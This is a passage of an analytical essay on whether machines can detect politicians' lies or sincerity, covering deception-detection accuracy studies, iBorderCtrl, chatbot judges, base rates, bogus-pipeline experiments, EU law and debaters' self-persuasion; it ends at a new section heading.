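A device that certified sincerity would therefore test only part of what voters mean when they call a politician honest. Unlike the study of Congress, it could separate politicians who hold a conviction from those who only use its language. But if Trump believes that vaccines cause autism, the device would correctly certify him as sincere, and parents would learn nothing about vaccines. Some might even take the result as evidence that he is right. The device would need a separate check of the claim itself, and voters would have to care about both results.

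## Machines that judge whether a person is lying

No existing machine can reliably show whether a politician believes what she is saying. Programs that analyse transcripts do better than people, who do only slightly better than chance. But researchers have tested these programs mostly on material such as hotel reviews, and on average they get about a quarter of statements wrong. The evidence for systems that read faces is weaker still. Even with a detector somewhat better than today's, most accusations would be false if the speakers it judged usually told the truth.

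### What people can do unaided

In a typical experiment, people watch or read strangers' statements, half of which are lies, and judge which are true. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016) reports that Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of earlier experiments put people's accuracy at 54%. People believed 61% of the true statements and 52% of the false ones, so whether a statement was a lie made little difference to their judgment.

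Ten Brinke and colleagues argue that people register lies unconsciously but hold back from saying so, because a wrong accusation can damage a friendship or the accuser's reputation. In one experiment they cite, people who expected a reward for accuracy were right 46% of the time, while people who thought the task unimportant were right 60% of the time, which suggests that deliberate thought interferes with detecting lies. Even if this theory is correct, an unconscious reaction is of little use to a voter deciding whether to believe a speech.

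### From a signal to a feeling to a lie

A machine can't observe a belief, so a system that analyzes faces or voices has to infer it. Suppose a camera records a candidate saying that her housing law lowered rents. The software detects that she is blinking more than usual, infers that she is anxious, and from that infers that she is lying.

Each of these inferences can fail. Bright lights also make people blink. *On manipulation by emotional AI* lists "highly questionable accuracy" among the criticisms of software that infers emotions from the body. Even if the candidate is anxious, she may be afraid that her honest figures will sound invented. A practised liar may feel no anxiety, and a candidate who has convinced herself that her claim is true isn't lying when she makes it.

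*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) cites a review of 158 possible signs of lying, which found most of them unreliable. The paper suggests this is because honest people work as hard as liars to appear honest in an interview with real consequences.

Governments have paid for such systems anyway. From 2007 to 2013, the United States spent $900 million on a programme that trained airport staff to spot potential terrorists using 94 criteria. According to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026), these included micro-expressions, facial expressions that last a fraction of a second and supposedly reveal hidden emotions. The programme led to racial profiling, and nobody had shown scientifically that it could work. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions spent £2.4 million on a voice-analysis system, then decided it wasn't useful. In a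 separate test, another voice analyser caught only 15% of the people who were lying.

### The iBorderCtrl trial

The European Union put €4.5 million into iBorderCtrl, a project to speed up checks on travellers entering by land, with pilots planned in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers would answer questions in front of a camera, and a border guard would interview anyone the system flagged. The developers said it detected "biomarkers of deceit".

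The system turned each second of video into 38 numbers, for things like left-eye blinks, facial reddening and head movements. One of the 38 was the person's gender. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, then scored each second as truthful or deceptive, and the system averaged the scores for each answer.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik doubt that iBorderCtrl's camera was fast enough to capture micro-expressions, which last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. Researchers typically film them at 200 frames per second. iBorderCtrl filmed at 30, so the shortest expressions would appear in only one or two frames.

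The developers trained and tested the network on 32 people playing roles. Those in the deceptive role got a false identity and packed a suitcase with a pretend drug package containing soap powder. They then answered 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?" They had nothing to lose if the system caught them, unlike a refugee with a false passport. Honest participants also lacked a refugee's reasons to be nervous.

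The developers trained the network on 30 of the participants and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one deceptive, to see how well it worked on new people. They did this nine times with different pairs. On average, the network was right about 76% of the time for truthful participants and 74% for deceptive ones, but its accuracy varied widely from person to person. It was right 100% of the time for five of the nine deceptive participants and only 10% of the time for another.

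The 74% is almost meaningless with so few people. By a standard calculation, the true average for deceptive participants, of whom there were nine, could be anywhere from about 47% to 100%, so the network may have been no better than chance at catching liars. The project's 86,586 video segments don't solve this problem, because thousands of segments of the same face can't show how other people behave when they lie.

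The developers also tested the network on people whose other video segments were in its training data, and accuracy rose to about 95%. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik reject this test because a border system has to judge people it was not trained on. The network may have learned how each participant looked in their role rather than how people look when they lie.

### Programs that read transcripts

Other systems analyse words instead of faces. Researchers collect statements they have labelled true or false, and a program learns which features distinguish them. Honest accounts, for example, tend to contain more details. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of this research and pooled the results of 3,653 models. Their average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The Skeptic's headline claim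 that AI is no better than people at spotting a liar is therefore wrong for programs trained to analyse text.

But 74.4% probably overestimates accuracy on political speech. About 42% of the studies used fake reviews, and the most popular collection took its genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and its fake ones from paid online workers. A program could tell these apart by learning how paid workers write. Only 24% of the models were tested on a separate set of data after training, and this testing lowered measured accuracy by about 5 points. Some programs did no better than chance when tested on a new subject, such as plans instead of opinions.

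Loconte and colleagues think there is a ceiling of 70 to 75%, because trained people who score transcripts by hand also reach about 70%. I am less sure. An average over thousands of models, many of them trained on badly labelled data, doesn't show how well the best possible program could do. Still, newer methods have not helped as much as one might expect. Large language models were slightly less accurate than simple statistical programs, perhaps because researchers mostly just asked them for a verdict instead of training them for the task. (The review covers studies found up to March 2025, so it leaves out the latest models.)

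Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) built a typical classifier for *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. They asked people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans and offered a £2 bonus if a reader believed the false one. They trained the classifier on 1,536 statements, and it classified about 67% of them correctly. It identified 81% of the lies but also labelled 47% of the true statements as lies.

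### Asking a chatbot for a verdict

A voter is more likely to paste a speech into a chatbot than to train a classifier. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about whether the speaker liked a friend. It classified most of those statements as truthful, but it classified more than three-quarters of people interrogated about cheating as liars.

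More recent models did no better in Markowitz and Levine's next study, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026). Four models judged 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and denials of cheating. Their overall accuracy was 54.6%, almost exactly the human average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, though none of the four was among the top models of 2026.

The models also received instructions based on seven scientific theories of lying. Accuracy varied only from 51% to 59% depending on the theory, but the share of statements the models judged truthful varied from 32% to 88%. Whoever writes a detector's instructions can therefore largely decide how many people it classifies as liars without making it any more accurate. A political party could offer voters a "lie detector" that readily labels anyone's statements as lies and use it only on its opponents' speeches, without falsifying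 any results.

The highest accuracy for a 2026 model comes from *Lie detection and language models*, by the pseudonymous blogger Philosophy bear (2026). The test used transcripts of videos in which students and others talked about people they knew. Each speaker both told the truth and lied about someone they liked and about someone they disliked. People who watched the videos were right 51.8% of the time. Given a true and a false statement by the same speaker, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol picked the lie 69.2% of the time.

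Philosophy bear did better with a much smaller model, Ministral 3 8B, without asking it for an opinion. A simple statistical program learned which patterns in the model's internal numbers went with lies as the model processed each statement. It correctly classified 74.8% of single statements and 87.4% of pairs. It reached 94.3% when it also had the speaker's other two statements, labeled to show which was true, though Philosophy bear calls this last result provisional.

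The program seems to have detected feelings rather than lies, even though these figures look impressive. The patterns that revealed false claims to dislike someone did not reveal false claims to like someone. A general sign of lying should have worked for both. More likely, the program picked up warmth that remains in people's words when they pretend to dislike a friend.

In politics, a program of this kind might expose a senator who endorses a rival she despises, because she is in much the same position as these speakers. A claim that a law lowered rents is different because it doesn't depend on hiding a feeling about anyone.

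### Why politicians are hard to test

I found no good test of any detector on politicians whose real beliefs were known, and the data used to train video detectors is far from what such a test would need. *SVC 2026* (2026), which announces a competition for these systems, lists training data including clips of defendants and witnesses, people describing pictures, and the same recordings about friends that Philosophy bear used. *DeceptionX* (2026) lists a collection called POLLY with 146 clips of public speech, half of them labelled deceptive, which is a very small sample for learning how lying differs across speakers, languages and subjects.

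Labeling the clips correctly is a bigger problem than collecting enough of them. In an experiment, researchers know who lied because they told people to lie. A fact-checker can establish that a politician's claim was false, but not that the politician knew it. A program trained on fact-checks would treat honest errors and self-deception as lies, and would miss lies that happened to be true.

The same problem limits the method that reached 94.3%. A program could compare a politician's new statement with thousands of her earlier ones, but few of those come with a reliable record of what she privately thought. Leaked messages or diaries could provide that record for some politicians, but they would often be better evidence of a lie than anything the program found in a politician's style.

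### When most statements are true

Suppose a newspaper runs 1,000 political statements, 100 of them lies, through a detector that is right 80% of the time on both lies and truths. The detector flags 80 of the lies and, by mistake, 180 of the truths. Only 80 of the 260 statements it flags, or 31%, are lies.

In general, if a share *p* of statements are lies, and the detector correctly identifies a share *s* of lies and a share *t* of truths, the share of its accusations that are correct is:

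*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*))

The table applies this formula to several cases.

| Detector | Share of statements that are lies | Lies flagged per 1,000 statements | Truths flagged per 1,000 statements | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Right 80% of the time | 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Right 80% of the time | 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |
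| Right 95% of the time | 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| Weekend-plans classifier | 10% | 81 | 424 | 16% |
| iBorderCtrl, using its reported rates | 5% | 37 | 232 | 14% |

The iBorderCtrl row follows a calculation by Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, who had to assume that 5% of travellers lie because the project's public documents don't make the share clear. At the reported error rates, about a quarter of travellers would have to be lying for half of the system's accusations to be correct.

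Experiments usually avoid this problem by making half the statements lies. Markowitz and Levine used a more realistic share of lies in a set of interviews that human judges usually get right more than 70% of the time, and their AI judge's accuracy fell to 15.9%. Accuracy can fall this low when a detector accuses most people and most of them are honest.

Overall accuracy can make a useless detector look good. If 10% of statements are lies, a program that calls every statement true will be right 90% of the time but catch no lies. The models reviewed by Loconte and colleagues would be less accurate, at about 84%, when nine in ten statements belong to one category.

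Running the same test twice would help only if the errors were independent. In the example with 260 accusations, an independent second test would flag 64 of the lies and 36 of the truths again, so 64% of the remaining accusations would be correct. But a candidate who blinks a lot in her first interview will probably blink a lot in her second. A different kind of evidence, such as an email in which she admits that rents rose, would help far more.

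A detector is also more useful if journalists use it only on statements they already have reason to doubt. If half of those are lies, 80% of its accusations would be correct. But nobody knows what share of politicians' statements are lies, and a party's supporters and opponents would probably guess very differently.

### Who accuses whom

A detector can also change how willing people are to call someone a liar. After building their classifier, von Schenk and colleagues had 2,040 people each judge one statement about weekend plans. The judges knew that half the statements were lies. They earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and the statement's writer could lose a bonus if accused of lying.

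Without the classifier, 19% of judges accused someone of lying, compared with 30% when everyone saw its verdict. In another group, judges could buy the verdict for £0.05, and about a third did. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of these buyers made the accusation, compared with 40% of judges who saw the same verdict without asking for it.

These rates don't show whether the extra accusations were fair. The published figures allow a rough count for each group of 510 judges:

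| Group | Accusations | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| Judges could buy the verdict | 162 | 83 | 79 |

Showing everyone the verdict more than doubled the correct accusations and hardly changed the number of false ones, a better result than the higher accusation rate suggests. The group that could buy the verdict did less well, although the difference between 61 and 79 false accusations could be due to chance. Both results depend on half the statements being lies. If only 10% had been lies, and the judges who saw the verdict had behaved the same way, about 15% of their accusations would have been correct.

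In a fourth group, judges who tried to buy a verdict but couldn't get one made accusations at about the same rate as judges who hadn't tried, so the people who wanted a verdict were not simply more suspicious. Politics may be different. Few people have strong feelings about a stranger's weekend, but a voter who asks a machine whether an opposing candidate is lying may be hoping for a yes.

People often resist a machine's accusation of lying when they haven't asked for it. For *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements about accidents, operations and missed deadlines, along with verdicts from an invented AI. Participants learned that the AI was right either 54% or 89% of the time, then rated each statement from certain lie to certain truth. When the AI's verdict was "lie", their ratings were on average 19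 points out of 100 closer to the truth end than the AI's, but when its verdict was "truth", they were only 5 points closer to the lie end.

The researchers also found that people departed further from the AI's accusations when it was more confident. This is partly arithmetic, since someone who ignored the AI and rated every statement 60 would be further from a verdict of 5 than from a verdict of 45. It is clearer that people lost accuracy by ignoring the AI. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the better AI scored 0.90 alone, while people who had its help scored 0.76.

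People can also trust a detector too much when they don't know how accurate it is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) used transcripts of an American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. One version of the AI was right only 20% of the time, worse than picking at random. Participants became less accurate after seeing its guesses, unless the researchers had told them how accurate it was.

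A company that sells a political lie detector should publish how often it is wrong on political speech, measured on a sample with a realistic share of lies. A single accuracy figure from tests on hotel reviews would encourage the kind of misplaced trust that hurt the game-show participants.

### Two governments with the same detector

In July 2022, news outlets reported that an artificial intelligence institute in the Chinese city of Hefei had claimed it could use facial expressions and brain signals to gauge how Communist Party members responded to political education. The institute soon took the announcement down. The claim shows what the institute wanted to build, but it isn't evidence that the system worked. To check whether it did, outsiders would need a reliable record of what the members really thought, which is hard to get from people who could suffer for giving the wrong answer.

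Gauging a member's response to a lesson is also different from detecting a lie, because a member may be bored by something they believe, or may pay close attention to look for mistakes.

Suppose a government uses a lie detector that is right 80% of the time on 1,000 officials declaring their financial interests, 100 of whom are lying. If the detector flags an official, auditors check that person's bank records. They examine 260 people instead of 1,000 and find 80 of the 100 liars. The other 180 are honest officials who have to go through an audit, but their records clear them.

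The other government asks party members whether they support its policies and demotes everyone the detector flags. No bank record can show what a member privately believes, so the 180 loyal members cannot clear themselves. The government may not mind, since members who think the machine works may be more careful about what they say.

Greater accuracy would help the honest officials, because fewer of them would face an audit. It would also spare some loyal party members, but it would expose more of those who hide their views out of fear.

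### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition systems, which it defines as AI systems that infer a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as the face or voice. Since February 2025, it has banned using AI to infer emotions from such data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, an employer cannot scan job applicants' faces for signs of nervousness.

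The Act allows emotion recognition elsewhere but classes it as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight, though the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties. Since August 2026, organizations that use emotion recognition have also had to tell the people they analyse, except in some criminal investigations. Lie detectors for police and border guards are also high-risk. A system like iBorderCtrl would therefore remain legal if it met the requirements, but an employer could not use the same technology to read its staff's emotions.

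These rules would barely affect a voter who points a lie-detection app at a politician on television. The Act's duties for users don't apply to purely personal, non-professional activity, though the company that supplied the app would still have duties.

A journalist who does the same thing for a newspaper is doing it as part of their job, and would probably have to tell the politician. The workplace ban might also apply, since a parliament is where politicians work, but this is less clear. The ban is mainly meant to protect people from those with power over them at work, so it probably doesn't stop a reporter from analysing a minister's speech. It is more likely to stop a party from scanning the faces of its own staff.

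It is also uncertain whether a sincerity detector counts as emotion recognition. A program that infers from the candidate's voice that she is anxious clearly does. If it instead infers that she doesn't believe what she is saying, it is inferring a belief, although a regulator could argue that it is inferring an intention to deceive.

The emotion recognition rules apply only to systems that use biometric data, which does not include written words. They therefore cover face-reading systems, which have the weakest evidence behind them, but not programs that read only a transcript, the kind voters and journalists can most easily use.

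## How people answer when they think a machine can read them

A lie detector that doesn't work can still change what people say if they believe it works. Since about 1970, psychologists have used sham detectors to get franker answers about prejudice, smoking and other sensitive subjects. Their experiments are the best evidence that detection makes people more honest. The evidence is fairly good for behaviour such as smoking, but much weaker for beliefs.

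### A machine that seems to know the answer

In *The Bogus Pipeline*, Jones and Sigall (1971) named the method after psychologists' old wish for a direct pipeline to the soul. They assumed that nobody wants to be caught out by a machine. In Sigall and Page's version, the participant first filled in a short questionnaire on harmless subjects such as films and music, and an accomplice secretly copied the answers.

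The experimenter then seated the participant at a console with a steering wheel and a scale from −3 to 3, and attached electrodes to their forearms. He told the participant that the machine detected tiny muscle movements and so recorded their first impulse to turn the wheel. As he read the questionnaire aloud, lights flashed and the accomplice, in the next room, moved the meter's needle to each answer the participant had given earlier. On one item, the experimenter invited the participant to try to fool the machine. Once the needle had matched every answer, he covered the meter, moved on to the sensitive questions and asked the participant to predict each reading.

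In the best-known experiment, 60 white men rated how well 22 traits described either "Americans" or, in the language of the time, "Negroes". Half predicted the machine's readings and half filled in an ordinary form. The table shows the average ratings for two traits on a scale from −3 (uncharacteristic) to 3 (characteristic).

| Trait | Group | Ordinary form | Sham machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Americans | −0.27 | 0.60 |
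| Honest | Black people | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Lazy | Americans | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Lazy | Black people | −0.73 | 0.60 |

The men rated Black people as more honest than Americans in general on the form, but as less honest with the machine. The differences are large, but each average comes from only about 15 men. A later experiment with 120 white students found only three effects across 22 traits.

Sigall and Page also had women watch a man be needlessly rude to a caller who had dialled a wrong number. Women who gave ordinary ratings said they liked him, while those who thought the machine was reading them said they disliked him, which in this case is easier to believe.

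*20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found that, on average, the bogus pipeline method reliably made answers less socially desirable. The effect was larger when participants had to guess the machine's reading. Roese and Jamieson conclude that the method makes people's answers more truthful, though they describe the earlier evidence for this as indirect.

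### Truer, or only less flattering?

An unflattering answer isn't necessarily true. Jones and Sigall recognised that their participants might have stopped lying, but they also considered two other explanations. One was that people have no exact rating in mind and prefer to err on the harsh side, because predicting prejudice and turning out tolerant is less embarrassing than the reverse. This doesn't easily explain why the men rated Americans more favourably with the machine.

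The other possibility was that the machine changed how people understood the question. People filling in a form may report their considered opinions, while people predicting what their muscles will reveal may think about their gut reactions. Both groups could then be answering honestly. Jones and Sigall also admitted that they didn't know how much of the difference would have remained if Sigall had simply asked the first group to be completely candid.

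Plant, Devine and Brazy (2003), in *The Bogus Pipeline and Motivations to Respond Without Prejudice*, developed the idea that people answer a different question when they think a machine can read them. They first measured whether students avoided prejudice because of their own values, because of what others would think, or both. The students then reported their views of Black people privately, directly to an experimenter, or while attached to a sham machine.

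Plant and colleagues expected the machine to affect students who wanted to avoid prejudice both because of their own beliefs and because they worried about other people's reactions. Earlier research had found that these students reject stereotypes but notice that stereotypes still come to mind, so they would expect the machine to detect this. If the machine only stopped people from faking, it should mainly affect students who worry about other people's reactions. The results did depend on the students' motives, and Plant and colleagues conclude that answers to the machine reflect people's awareness of their own bias, while private answers reflect what they personally believe.

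A voter may sincerely think that women make equally good leaders and still feel a moment of doubt when he sees a woman running for president. If he is attached to a machine he thinks can read him, he might predict that it will find him biased. Anyone using such a machine in politics would be wrong to treat that prediction as his real opinion and his usual answer as a lie.

### Checking the answers against breath and saliva

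To find out whether answers become truer, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on what people say. Smoking leaves such evidence in breath and saliva. In *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity*, Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley combined 30 comparisons with about 6,400 participants, many of them schoolchildren. Researchers told some participants that a test of their breath or saliva would reveal whether they smoked, and the others just answered a questionnaire.

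Overall, the warning barely increased the share who said they smoked (0.05 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.09). But in the six comparisons that used the test results to exclude non-smokers, the effect was 0.31 SD. If half of smokers would admit to smoking without the warning, that is an increase of about 15 percentage points.

The overall effect is probably so small because most participants had nothing to hide. If 10% of pupils smoke, and a warning raises the share of smokers who admit it from 50% to 65%, the share of all pupils who say they smoke rises only from 5% to 6.5%. A study with 200 pupils in each group would probably miss that difference.

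The 0.31 SD effect is the best evidence here that the threat of detection makes people answer truthfully. The tests misclassify some non-smokers as smokers, and the six results varied widely, but most of the additional admissions of smoking were probably true.

Results for alcohol and drugs are less consistent. According to *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, sham checks have generally failed to make adolescents report more substance use, and a meta-analysis found no benefit for alcohol or marijuana. In one experiment, however, more people reported drinking and illegal drug use. In another, pregnant women were nearly twice as likely to report drinking if they thought the researchers would check. They may have had more reason than most people to hide it.

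Many studies of sham detectors have no independent record to check answers against, so they assume that more embarrassing answers are more honest. Zaal, Ongena and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling honest responding*, found three papers from 2017 to 2021 that tested sham detectors. Two of them reported that people gave less socially desirable answers. The review counted a method as successful if it significantly changed what people said, whether or not anyone had checked the answers.

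The smoking studies make it plausible that a trusted detector would stop some politicians from lying about their beliefs, but they don't test this. A saliva test can't show what someone thinks of a housing law. Smokers also know whether they smoked this week, whereas a politician may be unsure what they think of a law or have conflicting feelings about it.

Protecting people from detection can also get honest answers. In one of the smoking comparisons, the threat of a test got no more admissions than a randomized questionnaire, which hides what each person's answer means even from the researchers. For citizens who hide their political views out of fear, such protection may work as well as the threat of exposure, and it is much less harmful.

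### How long people would believe in the machine

The effect depends on people believing the machine works. In the smoking studies, it was almost zero (0.01 SD) when researchers only told people about the test, 0.22 SD when they showed a video, and about 1 SD when they demonstrated the test live. But only one study used live demonstrations, and only 36 people saw them.

Jones and Sigall tell an old story about a prince who sent blindfolded suspects, one at a time, into the next room to pull a donkey's tail. He told them the donkey would bray when the guilty man pulled its tail. He had dusted the tail with black powder, and the guilty man, afraid to touch it, came out with clean hands. The trick stops working once people hear about it, because a guilty man will then pull the tail like everyone else.

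Something similar could happen to a detector that millions of people use. Suppose it catches 80% of lies and its mistakes are independent. Someone who tells it five lies has a 67% chance of getting away with at least one:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Honest people would also stop trusting the machine if it marked their true answers as lies. The earlier experiments avoided this problem because the accomplice made sure the machine was always right, and participants had little time to discover its faults. A real device is far less accurate.

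People could still trust the machine for longer than its accuracy justifies. In some experiments, participants insisted that the sham machine worked even after researchers had told them it was fake. A liar who gets away with it also has little reason to tell anyone, so the public may hear mostly about the lies a detector catches. The experiments don't show whether trust would last or fade over months or years of use.

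### Oaths as lie detectors

Some societies may have had something like a trusted lie detector for generations. The economist David Friedman suggests studying societies whose members believed that a false oath would bring supernatural punishment. The Comanche, for example, believed that a person who lied under a certain form of oath would die. In seventeenth-century England, one argument against hearsay evidence was that the person being quoted had not sworn an oath.

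Friedman proposes this as a way to learn what a reliable lie detector would do, but he gives no figures on how honest people were in these societies. The English argument shows that some people expected oaths to make testimony more trustworthy, but not that oaths had that effect. To test that, a historian would need cases in which later evidence, such as a document or a confession, revealed whether sworn witnesses had told the truth.

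A belief in deadly oaths may also be harder to disprove than a belief that a machine can read people. If a man who swore falsely dies ten years later, his neighbours can still blame the oath, but a person the machine misjudges knows at once that it is wrong.

The closest modern evidence comes from surveys. Zaal and colleagues found three papers that tested the effect of asking people to answer honestly or to promise to do so, and two reported less socially desirable answers. A promise to a researcher carries no threat of death, so these results are weak evidence about the Comanche, but they suggest that some people become more candid without any threat of detection.

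### Adapting to what the AI seems to want

People don't always become more honest when they expect a machine to judge them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for jobs or college places. Participants who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a human.

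In one experiment, some participants described how they approached tasks without any mention of assessment. Their average score for analytical thinking was 5.42 out of 7. It was 5.60 among people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. So the AI moved people more than twice as far from their ordinary description of themselves as a human assessor did. (The ordinary description is also only what people say about themselves, so it isn't a perfect measure of the truth.)

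The effect also appeared when people had something to gain. Participants who wanted to join a research pool ranked eight of their own qualities, four analytical and four intuitive. The typical participant ranked the two kinds equally when the assessor was human, but the analytical qualities ranked higher when it was an algorithm.

The effect seems to arise because people think AI values analysis. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to consider how their expectations of the algorithm could be wrong, the effect disappeared. When they asked why the algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition, participants ranked their analytical qualities slightly lower than they did for a human. People were adapting to what they believed about the machine, and those beliefs may have been wrong.

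Besides telling the truth or coming to believe the lie, a speaker could respond to a sincerity detector by learning to hide the signs it looks for. If the candidate with the housing law thinks the detector treats hesitation as a sign of lying, she could rehearse her claim about falling rents until she says it smoothly. She would still know the claim is false, and voters would hear the same falsehood in a more confident voice. An honest opponent might rehearse too, so the detector would increasingly measure preparation instead of sincerity.

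These results are consistent with the experiments with sham machines. Those participants had seen a machine that seemed to identify their answers and seemed impossible to fool, so their best option was to agree with it. Goergen and colleagues told people only that an AI would assess them, which left them free to exaggerate. People are therefore more likely to be candid with a detector if they think it is infallible, and to perform for it if they think they can influence it. Since real detectors make many mistakes, politicians with good advisers would probably learn to perform.

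### Why these studies can't show self-deception

A sham machine discourages people from saying what they don't believe. It gives people who have convinced themselves no reason to change their answers, because they expect its readings to match what they say. If someone's answers stay the same when the experimenter attaches the electrodes, the experiments can't show whether that person is well informed, self-deceived or doubtful that the machine works.

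These studies also give people almost no time to change their beliefs. Participants learn about the machine and answer the sensitive questions in the same session, whereas a politician who expects a test in the autumn could spend the summer reading favourable reports. Smoking is an especially poor subject for detecting self-deception, because few daily smokers could convince themselves that they don't smoke.

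The AI assessment studies can't show it either, because they measured only how people presented themselves. De Bellis's claim that "we become what we believe AI wants to see", quoted in the University of St.Gallen's *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, goes beyond what the experiments measured. When participants switched from an AI assessor to a human one several days later, they described themselves as less analytical again. This looks more like adapting to an audience than a lasting change in self-image, though some may have believed each description when they gave it.

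To show self-deception, researchers would have to give people a reason to want a false belief and clear evidence against it, then measure what they privately believe. They could only show that a detector causes it by also telling a random half, weeks in advance, that a machine will test their sincerity. If that half believed the false claim more often, even when offered money for accuracy, the detector would have made their statements more sincere but less accurate. Research on debaters has tested whether a reason to argue for one side can change private beliefs, but without a detector.

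## Debaters who come to believe the side they were given

Competitive debaters often have to argue for a side they did not choose. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) found that 15 minutes of preparation was enough to shift debaters' private estimates of the facts towards that side. This is the best evidence that a need to persuade can change what people believe, though the shift was modest and nobody was testing the debaters' sincerity.

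### A side drawn by lot

In politics it is hard to tell whether people argue for a position because they believe it or come to believe it because they argue for it. Debating competitions avoid this problem because a lottery assigns each debater a side. The debaters know this, so they have no reason to treat their assignment as evidence of which side is right.

Schwardmann and colleagues collected 4,854 surveys from 473 debaters at four international tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. Most were students, and on average the debaters had more than two years of debating experience. The 19 motions covered subjects such as breaking up technology companies and free movement in the European Union. After hearing a motion, debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. They completed one survey just before the hour-long debate and another just after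 it, before they knew who had won.

The surveys measured three things. Debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. One was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free travel zone, did their country more harm than good. Debaters also estimated how likely supporters of the motion were to win most of the other debates on it, a measure of confidence in the case rather than in themselves. Finally, they split a sum of up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

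The table shows how much further debaters who argued for a motion leaned towards it than debaters who argued against it.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the motion (0 to 100) | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the case for the motion (0 to 100) | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online tournaments only) |
| Donations (nine steps) | 0.10 steps, not distinguishable from zero | 0.20 steps |

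Before the debate, the gaps between the two sides in factual belief and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. The average gap across all three measures was 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. The laboratory gaps may have been larger because researchers picked unusually divisive topics, and journals may also have preferred striking results.

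The gap in factual beliefs also varied widely between motions. It was 0.83 SD on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, but −0.28 SD on seizing empty homes during a housing shortage, where debaters leaned away from the side they were given. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among more experienced debaters and 10 among the others, but experience made no difference to the gap in confidence. If politicians resemble experienced debaters, they may judge the facts more accurately than the strength of their own case.

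### An hour of hearing the other side

The debate did not clearly bring the two sides' factual beliefs back together. The gap narrowed by about 2 points, but the 95% interval runs from a narrowing of 6 points to a widening of nearly 2. Debating may therefore have removed much of the gap, but not all of it.

Debaters had listened to their opponents. At the online tournaments, they could name 3.5 arguments for the other side on average after the debate, up from 2.8 before. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters also shrank. Those whose politics matched the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that supported it before the debate, but only 1.4 points more inclined afterwards. Discussion seems to have weakened the opinions people brought with them more than the positions they were assigned.

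At the end of the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues asked the debaters about the facts again. About 80% of the post-debate gap remained the next day, although they had argued about at least one other subject by then. The researchers could not contact them later, so nobody knows whether the gap lasted a week. A politician, unlike a debater, may have to defend the same claim for years.

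### Did the debaters believe their answers?

To encourage honest answers, the researchers entered debaters in a lottery that favoured accuracy. A debater who gave a statement a probability of *r* won a prize with probability 1 − (*R* − *r*)², where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. For someone who really thinks the probability is *p*, the expected chance of winning is:

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

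The last term, the penalty for misreporting, is zero when *r* equals *p*, so the honest answer is the best one. At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly set the prize at €5 or €50. The larger prize did not reduce the gap in factual beliefs. It may have reduced the gap in confidence, but the difference could be due to chance.

This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because the lottery discourages large exaggerations but does little to discourage shifts as small as those the study found. A debater who thought a statement had a 50% chance of being true but answered 57% would lower their chance of winning by 0.07², or about half a percentage point. With a €50 prize, that is an expected loss of about 25 cents, and only if the researchers chose that question for payment.

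Most of the debaters probably believed their answers, since they had little reason to exaggerate in a private survey and readily admitted to having heard good arguments from their opponents. Experienced judges at the tournaments predicted the effect, so the bias persists even though the debating community knows about it.

It is less clear whether the debaters deceived themselves. During preparation, they thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other. This imbalance statistically accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence and 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. Someone who spends 15 minutes on one side's arguments and forgets to allow for that has made a mistake, but didn't necessarily make it because it was useful.

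The debaters were also mostly guessing, whereas the candidate with the housing law has a table showing that rents rose. She would have to explain that table away, which is much harder than moving a guess from 50% to 57%. The study shows that having to persuade others pushes beliefs in a convenient direction, but not that it can overcome clear evidence.

### Overconfidence before an interview

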